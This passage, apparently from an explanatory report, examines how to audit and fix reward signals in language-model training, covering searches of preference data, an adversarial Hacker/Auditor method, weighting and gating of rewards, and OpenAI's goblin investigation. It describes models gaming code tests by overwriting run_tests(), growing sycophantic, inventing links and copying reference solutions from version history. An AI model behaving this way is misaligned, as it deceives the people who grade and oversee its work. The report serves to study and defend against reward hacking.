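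Each entry $d_j$, called a feature, is a fixed pattern of activations, and $z_j$ is its strength on that token. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to correspond to something recognisable, such as bold text or a refusal. Bhalla and colleagues' dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which about 128 are active on a typical token. It accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations on Dolci, so the search can't detect differences that lie only in the other 17%.

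A single feature can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to occur together and have a language model describe each group from examples. They then search in two ways.

The feature-conditioned pipeline begins with the responses. It sorts the pairs into 512 groups by what the two responses contain, ignoring which one people or models preferred. For each pair, let $u_m$ be the share of features in cluster $m$ that appear only in the preferred response, minus the share that appear only in the rejected one. The pipeline compares the average of $u_m$ inside group $g$ with its average everywhere else:

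$$\Delta_{g,m} = \bar{u}_m(\text{inside } g) - \bar{u}_m(\text{outside } g)$$

The subtraction removes differences that occur across the whole dataset. For example, if preferred responses are generally longer, most features will appear in them more often, and that difference isn't specific to any subject.

The prompt-conditioned pipeline begins with features that occur together in prompts. It takes the prompts where these features are strongest and looks for unusual differences between the preferred and rejected responses. It can therefore distinguish data that favours refusing dangerous requests from data that favours refusing ordinary requests for advice, whereas a count over the whole dataset would mix the two.

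Bhalla and colleagues tested these predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measuring how the features in its answers changed. The feature-conditioned predictions matched the actual changes well (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned ones less well (R² = 0.58). A likely reason is that the prompt groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the results are weaker evidence about prompts unlike the training data.

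The feature-conditioned pipeline found Dolci pairs in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request. As it predicted, DPO weakened the model's safeguards, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The prompt-conditioned pipeline found behaviours that few auditors would have thought to list:

- agreeing with users' speculative ideas about physics
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
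- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- adding links to answers on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented

All four increased after DPO.

### Trying to remove the incentives

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of stopping a model from learning a behaviour, including data filtering and reward shaping. Data filtering removes the pairs, or the individual words, in which a feature accounts for the preference. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the feature's score from the reward.

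Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, then drops the instruction. For example, a model told to be cheerful doesn't have to change much to produce cheerful training responses, so it should learn less cheerfulness. Activation steering follows the same logic, but adds a pattern to the model's activations instead of an instruction to the prompt.

All four reduced traits that Bhalla and colleagues had planted in about 5% of the training data, such as weaving goblins into explanations. Filtering out single words did less against diffuse traits such as formality. The behaviours that were already in Dolci proved harder to control, as the attempt to restore the safeguards illustrates:

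| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| DPO with 5% of pairs filtered out | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| DPO with steering | 5.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

Reward shaping reduced harmful responses most, but the model failed to answer 15.6% of harmless requests, compared with 1.2% after ordinary DPO. Filtering undid the damage with far fewer of these failures, but it can only remove what the data would have taught, whereas a larger shaping penalty can push the model further. The last three rows show the best of several settings, up to 12 for steering, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

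Steering was also unreliable. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the preferred responses on a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful responses fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%. When they steered the rejected responses instead, it fell to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve the safeguards, so they left it out of those results.

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes one at a time. Every method also affected kinds of formatting it wasn't aimed at. Simple classifiers built to detect one kind responded to heavy formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but removed less of the formatting overall.

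The narrow behaviours were the hardest to remove. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Broader sycophancy hardly changed. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and stronger reward shaping lowered its accuracy without noticeably reducing its sycophancy.

The questionable fan fiction still increased somewhat after Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which is used in an earlier stage of training. An auditor who searches only the preference data can therefore find a real incentive, remove it, and still see the behaviour increase.

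Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to an assumption that all four methods share, that a reward is a sum of independent parts. Agreeing with a user about physics overlaps with agreeing with users in general, and with being polite and helpful, so it is hard to subtract on its own.

### Training a model to exploit the reward

A search of preference data can't find a high-scoring kind of response that appears nowhere in the data. Optimising against the reward model can. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, a language model called the Hacker trains on the reward

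$$r(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. $A$ is a second network's estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good. This second network is the Auditor. The Hacker earns more by scoring well with the reward model and by passing as genuine.

The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input and learns from genuine and suspect examples. The genuine examples are preferred responses from the preference data. A Hacker response counts as suspect if it outscores the preferred response and its activations are shifted from the rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's are. Beigi and colleagues keep updating the Auditor as the Hacker changes, and store past exploits so that the Auditor can still detect them.

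They then freeze the Auditor and use it in an ordinary training run, multiplying each reward by $A^\gamma$. At γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one that it rates 0.21 keeps 4%.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
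| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The gains came with little loss of usefulness. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary training, and slightly more programs passed tests that the model hadn't seen. But gaming was still nearly five times as common as it had been before reinforcement learning.

The reward model's activations evidently contain information that its final score loses. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's average ratings were 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4's average ratings, based only on the text, were 0.78 and 0.34.

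The Auditor's accuracy is harder to determine. Beigi and colleagues report error rates between 4% and 9% among high-scoring responses. In a separate comparison, the Auditor's average AUC (the chance that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit) was 0.82. An AUC that low is mathematically incompatible with those error rates on the same responses, so the Auditor's accuracy must depend heavily on which responses it judges.

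Beigi and colleagues tested only failures that already had names and measures, so their results don't directly show that the method finds unknown ones. One encouraging result is that a Hacker trained only on gaming code tests also became more sycophantic, its rate of sycophancy rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its reward favoured sycophancy. The Auditor generalised less well from one failure to another. Its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length, but 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and code, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

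The method also largely assumes that the preference data reflects quality. If raters preferred flattery, the Auditor would learn to treat flattery as quality. Beigi and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the preferred responses against a separate measure for each task, but someone has to know what to measure. The method would have been a poor fit for the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update, because the suspected bias was in the clicks themselves.

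The Auditor also does not describe the behaviour it flags, since it outputs only a single number. To find out what the suspect responses have in common, someone has to read them or have a language model propose descriptions, as in Obj-Disco.

### Deciding whether a finding is real

A candidate needs a description plain enough for someone else to use. The auditor can give it to two people who haven't seen the original examples and check whether they label new responses the same way. "Improves quality" would probably fail this test, while "adds web links when the user raises a sensitive subject" should pass. Agreement between models can't replace this check. When Chen and colleagues had 15 people score responses using the same descriptions and rubrics as the judge model, their scores correlated with the model's at only 0.50. A clear label can also misdescribe what a detector responds to, as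 with the formatting classifiers.

The finding should then hold on prompts not used in the search. Bhalla and colleagues split their data in half and keep a difference only if it has the same sign in both halves. Noise would pass that check half the time, and 512 groups and 814 feature clusters give more than 400,000 combinations, so some false alarms are inevitable. By default, they rank differences by the weaker of the two halves, which helps. A stronger check is to sample new responses from the current model, label them using the description, and measure the reward gap as for any other named behaviour.

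Finally, the auditor needs a test that changes only the suspected feature. For a reward model, Reber and colleagues' double editing method comes close. For preference data, the auditor can remove the suspect pairs and train again. Filtering out 5% of Dolci returned the rate of harmful responses almost exactly to its level before DPO, which is good evidence that those pairs were responsible. Another run with a random 5% removed would rule out the smaller dataset size as the cause.

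Retraining with a corrected objective is less conclusive. In one search, Chen and colleagues found an incentive to describe illegal activities in more detail. They replaced it with an objective that discouraged harmful advice and retrained the model, and ten new searches then found nothing misaligned. At the earlier success rate, ten misses in a row would happen by chance about once in 7,000 times, so the correction almost certainly changed the model. But an objective that discourages harmful advice would have this effect whether or not the original reward had encouraged such advice.

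## Changing or rejecting a metric that rewards the wrong behaviour

Suppose measurements confirm that the invented assistant's user-approval signal gives higher scores to answers that agree with false claims. The developer has at least seven ways to respond.

| Change | What it would mean for user approval | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight | Cut it from 0.1 to 0.02 | Other signals already discourage the behaviour |
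| Repair the grader | Retrain the click predictor on better data | The fault is specific and fixable |
| Restrict the prompts | Score only requests that contain no factual claims | The fault occurs on prompts the developer can recognise |
| Add a penalty | Subtract points for agreeing with a false claim | A reliable detector exists |
| Make it conditional | Count approval only if the answer passes a fact check | One signal clearly deserves priority |
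| Keep it as a held-out check | Track approval without training on it | The metric is informative but easy to exploit |
| Drop it | Delete the signal | Nobody would act on the number |

Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on small models and on tasks where a program can check the answer. How well they would work on a signal like user approval is partly guesswork.

### Lowering the weight

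Lowering a metric's weight is the easiest change, and in theory it should work. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a choice between two ways of answering in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In one of their settings, the careful way is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while the quick way is correct 10% of the time and always short. If correctness and brevity earn one point each, the careful way averages 1.01 points and the quick way 1.10. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the averages become 0.83 and 0.19, which seems to solve the problem.

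In one set of experiments, researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of test problems within four attempts. With the two rewards weighted equally, it solved 22.0%. Raising the weight on correctness to 0.9 and lowering the weight on length to 0.1 did not help, and the model solved 21.3%. In both runs that combined the rewards, the average answer shrank to nine tokens, a bare guess.

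Another experiment imitated a faulty grader by rewarding negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. With this reward weighted at 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving problems almost as well as before, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model eventually gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4% of the problems. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and all had the same result, though lower weights took longer to produce it.

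The culprit is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. On a hard problem where none of eight responses is correct, the only possible scores are 0 and the bonus $w$. If two responses earn the bonus, the advantage of each is

$$\frac{w - w/4}{w\sqrt{3}/4} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

and $w$ has cancelled out. On such problems a bonus of 0.01 pushes as hard as a bonus of 1.

Weighted sums don't always fail. In a small experiment, researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100 school mathematics problems three times, each time with a different reward. They instructed the model to put its final answer between tags.

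| Reward | Answers in the right format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 30% format, 70% accuracy | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Training on the format reward alone cut the model's accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025 within 20 steps. The same reward did no visible harm in the weighted sum, probably because almost any correct answer can also go between tags, whereas many problems are hard to solve in 200 tokens. These are single runs of a very small model, so the exact figures mean little, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

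### Repairing the grader or narrowing its use

Repairing the grader preserves the metric's purpose, and sometimes the repair takes little work. A program that grades mathematics has to find the final answer in the model's text before checking it. The same small experiment compared three rules for finding the answer on 500 responses, 140 of which a language-model judge marked correct.

| Rule for finding the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
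|---|---|---|
| Accept the right number anywhere in the text | 57 | 5 |
| Take the last number | 5 | 12 |
| Take the number between the tags | 2 | 96 |

An auditor could make this comparison in an afternoon, but the most accurate rule may not make the best reward. A model trained with the last-number rule solved 32% of 50 test problems, down from 46% before training, while models trained with the other two rules solved 46% and 48%. Chance could easily produce a gap like that with only 50 problems, and the ranking changed when the models answered with some randomness. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the audit after changing the metric.

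When a metric works well on most prompts, a developer might use it only on those. For example, Shapira and colleagues' reward models scored agreement above correction on only 30–40% of prompts, so the developer might use the approval signal on the rest. This requires a way to recognise the bad prompts in advance, and it assumes that the model won't carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another. That assumption is doubtful, because the model that Beigi and colleagues trained to game code tests also became more sycophantic, without any reward for sycophancy.

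### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

Verma gives the fullest account of a developer adding side rewards and then having to change them. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. At first Verma rewarded only correct answers, and the agent's accuracy levelled off around step 2,000, below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then graded answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. That kept training from stalling, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched.

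Some of the shortfall arose because the agent had too few turns to answer questions that needed several searches, not because of the rewards. When Verma allowed four turns, accuracy on those questions rose by about 15 points. Checking for limits like this takes less work than adding a metric.

To improve the searching itself, he added a reward for grounding (how well the retrieved text supports the answer) and penalties for cost, redundant searches and malformed actions:

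$$R = f + w_g\,G - w_c\,C - w_r\,D - w_a\,M$$

Here $f$ is the F1 score, $G$ is grounding, and $C$, $D$ and $M$ are the three penalties. Around step 500 of this run, exact match on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to about 19.9%, while the training score was near 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. The run collapsed around step 1,302, as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

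Verma says that the agent had learned to look busy, but his log is at least as consistent with the agent having learned to search too little. At step 1,000 it was making only about one search per question. The cost and redundancy penalties favour this, and one search is often too few for a question that depends on two facts.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If these two averages come from six datasets of that size, the 6.9-point drop is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not proof.

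### The correctness gate

Verma's solution was to make the side rewards depend on the answer:

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,\big(w_g\,G - w_c\,C - w_r\,D - w_a\,M\big)$$

The factor $f\,\sigma(f)$ is the gate. It is 0.731 for a perfect answer, 0.311 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0 for a completely wrong answer, which therefore earns nothing for good grounding.

This smooth gate has an advantage over an on/off switch because it gives partial credit. A nearly correct answer with good grounding scores above a nearly correct guess, so training can encourage grounding before the agent gets many answers fully right. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't help here because GRPO never differentiates the reward.

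He removed or changed parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered. The full design also included Clip-Cov, which limits the updates that most reduce the variety of the model's output.

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No side rewards at all | Collapsed, with excessive searching; stopped near step 600 |
| No gate, just the weighted sum | Kept training, but performed worse and declined |
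| No Clip-Cov | Kept training unevenly; got worse at multi-step questions |
| A constant gate | Worst of these four, in Verma's judgement |
| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
| No cost penalty | Paused near step 250 |
| No redundancy penalty | Not yet run |

Verma blames the original collapse on the structure of the weighted sum, but the run without a gate also used a weighted sum and did not collapse, though it did worse than the gated run. Clip-Cov may have prevented a collapse, since he added it only in a later version of the agent and apparently left it on in this ablation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that gating improved the result, which is how Verma himself puts it when discussing the ablations. Without the unfinished runs, nobody can say whether the cost penalty made the agent search too little.

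### How much accuracy a gate protects

To see what the gate changes, suppose answers are either right or wrong, so that $f$ is 1 or 0, and a policy's side rewards don't depend on whether its answer is right. Policy A is right 27% of the time and earns side rewards of 0.1, while Policy B is right 20% of the time and earns 0.4.

| | Weighted sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37 | 0.27 × (1 + 0.731 × 0.1) = 0.290 |
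| Policy B | 0.20 + 0.4 = 0.60 | 0.20 × (1 + 0.731 × 0.4) = 0.258 |

The sum favours B and the gate favours A. But if B can raise its side rewards above about 0.61, it wins under the gate as well. Verma writes that with a gate the only path to a higher reward is being right first, and that is too strong. If side rewards range from 0 to $s$, a policy can still come out ahead after giving up as much as

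$$\frac{0.731\,s}{1 + 0.731\,s}$$

of its correct answers. That is 7% for $s = 0.1$ and 23% for $s = 0.4$. A developer who uses a gate therefore still has to cap the side rewards. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains another search agent, does both. Its bonus for searching has an upper limit and is multiplied by the answer's accuracy score.

When penalties sit behind the gate, an agent that is going to get the answer wrong loses nothing by making twenty redundant searches first. And if the penalties on a right answer add up to more than about 1.37, that answer scores below a wrong one. *LexiHorizon* avoids the first problem by leaving its penalties for malformed and repetitive attempts outside the gate. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) instead gives no reward to attempts that break the format or run too long.

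### What a gate costs

Li and colleagues tested a gate on the same mathematics problems where lower weights had failed. Writing $c$ for correctness and $a$ for the side reward, both 0 or 1, their reward is

$$R = c\;\frac{1 + \lambda a}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems, about 5 points fewer than when rewarded for correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter. The smaller model lost about 3 points. On programming problems with a bonus for fast code, the larger model scored 59.5% with the gate, 59.3% with correctness alone and 35.0% with an equal-weight sum.

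A formula that combines correctness with another criterion can reward some correct answers no more than wrong ones. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and short. The larger model dropped to 21.9%, presumably because a long correct solution received no more reward than a wrong guess. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search with images, multiplies correctness by a score for search quality, so a correct answer with a search score of zero would also receive no reward. *Chaining the Evidence* avoids this by reserving a fixed share of the reward for correctness.

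A gate can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If every response to a prompt is wrong, they all score zero and GRPO makes no update. With 16 responses per prompt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will get every response wrong on 44% of prompts, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time will do so on 85%. Training on correctness alone has the same weakness, but ungated side rewards would have given the model something to learn from. For very hard tasks, Verma recommends fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

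Gating one reward on another can solve some of the problems with weights. Liu and colleagues count the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. They found that this protected the harder objective better than a larger weight did, and that changing the weights then had more of the intended effect.

For a chatbot, it is hard to decide which signal should control the gate. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each signal alone and trusting the one that moves the model least from its starting point, since a signal that is easy to exploit tends to pull the model towards strange new behaviour. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried, though they caution that a signal can move the model very little and still be wrong. Open-ended conversation may have no correctness signal. If the invented assistant's approval counted only when its helpfulness model gave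 a high score, any answer that the helpfulness model wrongly scored highly would earn both rewards.

### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreement, which assumes that the developer can tell which responses agree with a false claim. Real detectors make mistakes, and a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking shows the effects of those mistakes.

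The benchmark trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentions that the function `run_tests()` will check the solution, but not that the model can write its own version, which then replaces the real one. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. After 80 to 100 steps, it had found the trick in every run, and by the end about 79% of its responses passed only its own fake tests. When the loophole was closed, this happened about 0% of the time, so anyone who knows about a loophole like this should simply close it.

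The benchmark then leaves the loophole open and compares two interventions that use a detector. One subtracts the 3 points for correctness from any flagged response. The other discards flagged responses, so they don't affect the update. Each combination of detector and intervention had three runs.

A perfect detector, which reran the original tests, kept reward hacking at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with discarding. A developer who can rerun those tests could simply grade with them instead. Imperfect detectors gave mixed results. A linear probe judged only 80% of responses correctly during training, but the penalty based on it prevented reward hacking completely. Deliberately reversing 10% of the perfect detector's verdicts gave a worse result, with reward hacking averaging 15% because one of the three runs went wrong. Overall, reward hacking exceeded 20% in one penalty run and four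 discarding runs.

Penalties also punish honest solutions when the detector is inaccurate. At the same level of accuracy, penalties hurt coding performance slightly more than discarding did. Penalties based on a language-model judge that was right only about half the time still gave some protection, but the model being trained learned noticeably less about programming.

The penalty run that went wrong illustrates how large a penalty has to be. Correct code earned 3 points and correct formatting 0.5. With 90% of hacks caught, a hack was worth on average

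$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Hacking therefore still paid whenever the model couldn't solve the problem. To remove the incentive, the penalty has to exceed the gain from the behaviour divided by the share of cases caught, here 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points.

Detectors can become less accurate during training. In the runs where reward hacking took hold, their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs, responses grew far longer, and the judge was bad at assessing long responses. There were too few such runs to establish that the model was learning to evade detection, but a developer who relies on a penalty should keep checking the detector against fresh labels.

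Inoculation prompting, which the benchmark also covers, gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs.

### Why a weaker reward can be better

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality.

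In the model, the employer sets pay rates $\alpha$ for the measured results $\mu(t)$, and the worker chooses how much effort $t$ to give each task so as to maximise pay minus the personal cost of the effort, $\alpha^{\mathsf T}\mu(t) - C(t)$. The best contract is the one that makes the following as large as possible, given how the worker will respond:

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

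$B$ is the benefit to the employer. The last term is the cost of making a cautious worker's income depend on noisy measurements, where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\Sigma$ describes the noise.

Suppose the burden of work depends only on a worker's total effort, not on how they divide it among tasks. Raising the pay for one task then draws effort away from the others. If the employer can't measure one of those others, it can restore effort on that task only by paying less for the measurable one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no incentive pay, even when one task can be measured well. This result assumes that workers will put in some effort without incentive pay.

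An accurate metric can still deserve a low weight, or none, if it competes with a quality nobody can score. For example, user approval may measure satisfaction very well, but if candour has no metric, strongly rewarding approval will tend to make the model less candid.

Training a model differs from employing a worker in several ways. A model has no personal reason to limit its effort and no fixed supply of effort to divide up, so two behaviours compete only if the same response can't easily show both. The small model that learned format and accuracy together gave up neither. A model also isn't risk-averse. Noisy scores slow its training, but the developer doesn't have to compensate it for them, which removes one of the reasons for weak incentives in the economic model. Workers can anticipate how a contract will pay and change what they do at once, whereas training mostly reinforces what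 the model already produces. A developer can also read every response, repeat the training with different weights and discard a bad result, but an employer can't do the same with a year of someone's teaching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who can't measure performance well can instead restrict what workers are allowed to do. This idea applies easily to machine learning training. Preventing a model from replacing the test function is one such restriction, and it worked better than most of the detectors.

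### Keeping a metric out of training

Verma's training score did not show that his agent was getting worse. He noticed only because he was also measuring exact match on held-out questions. This is the main argument for leaving a useful metric out of the reward, because a higher score is no longer independent evidence of improvement once training optimises the metric.

A held-out metric should also come from a different source than the signals it checks. Exact match and F1 compare the answer with the same reference, so neither shows whether the agent found the answer or remembered it. Verma therefore logged what the agent searched for and whether the results supported its answer. For the invented assistant, expert ratings of correctness would be a better check on user approval than next-day return, which flattery could also raise.

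Using a held-out metric to choose between checkpoints gradually makes it less independent, particularly if the test is small. On 36 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. If 20 equally good checkpoints took such a test and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 16 points better than it was. With 500 questions, it would appear about 4 points better. Something like this seems to have happened to Verma, whose chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% on one dataset in a small evaluation and 55.6% with 500 questions. One solution is to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another.

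A large question set is not enough to make scores from a held-out metric comparable. Verma evaluated the same checkpoint twice with 500 questions per dataset and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. He has not resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the drop that first alerted him to the problem. Scores are comparable only if the questions, the prompt, the search tool and the rule for extracting answers stay the same.

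Dropping a metric from the reward can change the model's behaviour. When the small mathematics model trained on accuracy alone, its use of the required format fell from 39% to 6%. Verma's agent began searching excessively after he removed all the side rewards. Before removing a metric, an auditor should measure its reward gap for good behaviours as well as bad ones. If the metric has been rewarding a useful behaviour, the developer can keep it as a held-out metric for a few training runs and see whether that behaviour declines.

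## Checking predictions in training and tracing a behaviour to its cause

An auditor can use a reward gap to predict what training will do, then test the prediction with short training runs. The auditor writes the prediction down, trains the model with the new metric and again without it, counts the predicted behaviours at several checkpoints, and reads some of the responses. OpenAI has described tracking a behaviour through training both where a reward applied and where it didn't, and Anthropic has described reviewing training transcripts on a large scale. Developers haven't reported combining these steps to test a new metric.

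### Running a trial with and without the metric

For the invented assistant, the auditor might predict that after 500 training steps the model will agree with false claims in about 13% of responses with the approval signal and 8% without it. The record should include the prompts, the labelling instructions and the length of the trial, because the auditor could be tempted to change any of them after seeing the results.

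The two runs should start from the same model and differ only in the metric. At each checkpoint, the auditor tests both runs on prompts that the metric scores and on prompts that it doesn't.

| Where the behaviour becomes more common | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only in the run with the metric, and only on the prompts it scores | The metric rewards the behaviour, which hasn't spread |
| Only in the run with the metric, but on all prompts | The metric rewards the behaviour, which has spread |
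| In both runs | Something else in training encourages it |
| In neither run | The prediction was wrong, or the trial was too short |

A single pair of runs can mislead, because training is partly random. In the benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, three runs used the same settings and the same slightly faulty detector, but only one went badly wrong. If the budget allows, the auditor should repeat both versions with different random seeds.

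Small differences take many responses to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly this many responses from each run:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

For rates of 8.4% and 13.2%, that is about 650 responses per run. Real differences may be smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' opposing rubrics moved their models 2.95 percentage points apart after 1,000 steps, a difference that would take about 4,300 responses per run to detect in a single pair. After 10 steps the difference was 0.34 points, which would take about 320,000. A very short trial saves computation, but its effect may be too small to measure.

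A short trial can also suggest the wrong direction of change. In the earlier example with rare high scores, an auditor who stopped at β = 0.6 would have recorded a decline, although the behaviour later became far more common. Measuring the reward gap again at that point would have helped, because the gap had already risen to about zero.

Counting covers only the behaviours on the auditor's list, so someone also has to read transcripts to find others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes how the company did this for a whole training process. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning and had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning each one was. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. They found the model being trained recovering reference solutions from a project's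 version history, inventing missing inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing, and switching languages unexpectedly. This method can miss odd behaviour that the summarising model rates as ordinary, so researchers should also read some transcripts with that rating.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The fullest published account of tracing a behaviour back to a reward signal is OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

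With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that makes the word about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

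OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the concentration in Nerdy didn't yet show that a reward was the cause, because Nerdy also had its own system prompt, which told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. A prompt like that could produce some mentions of goblins on its own.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. This comparison calculates the within-prompt reward gap after the fact. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

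OpenAI didn't publish the size of the gap or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. A chance result is somewhat more likely than that because OpenAI picked this signal after comparing several. If there were many more than 21 datasets, though, chance would be a very poor explanation.

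A third of the goblin mentions still needed explaining, because they appeared without the Nerdy prompt and OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy responses. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI inferred that the model had learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to others.

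That reading is reasonable, since such a transfer would produce a parallel increase. But so would a second cause acting on every prompt, such as a general preference for whimsical metaphors in some other reward. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished the two explanations, but OpenAI described no such run. If goblins had stayed rare under both prompts in that run, that would have shown that the Nerdy reward caused both increases.

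OpenAI proposed that reusing the model's outputs as training data then made the problem worse. In its account, training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded responses mention goblins, and goblins become more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. As evidence, OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so it helps to read examples before deleting them. The search showed that the words were in the data, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this loop added to the habit.

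OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This fits OpenAI's account of how the habit spread, but it doesn't show how much came from the reward and how much from inherited examples. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction doesn't remove the cause, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back.

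### The training Anthropic left out of Claude Opus 4.8

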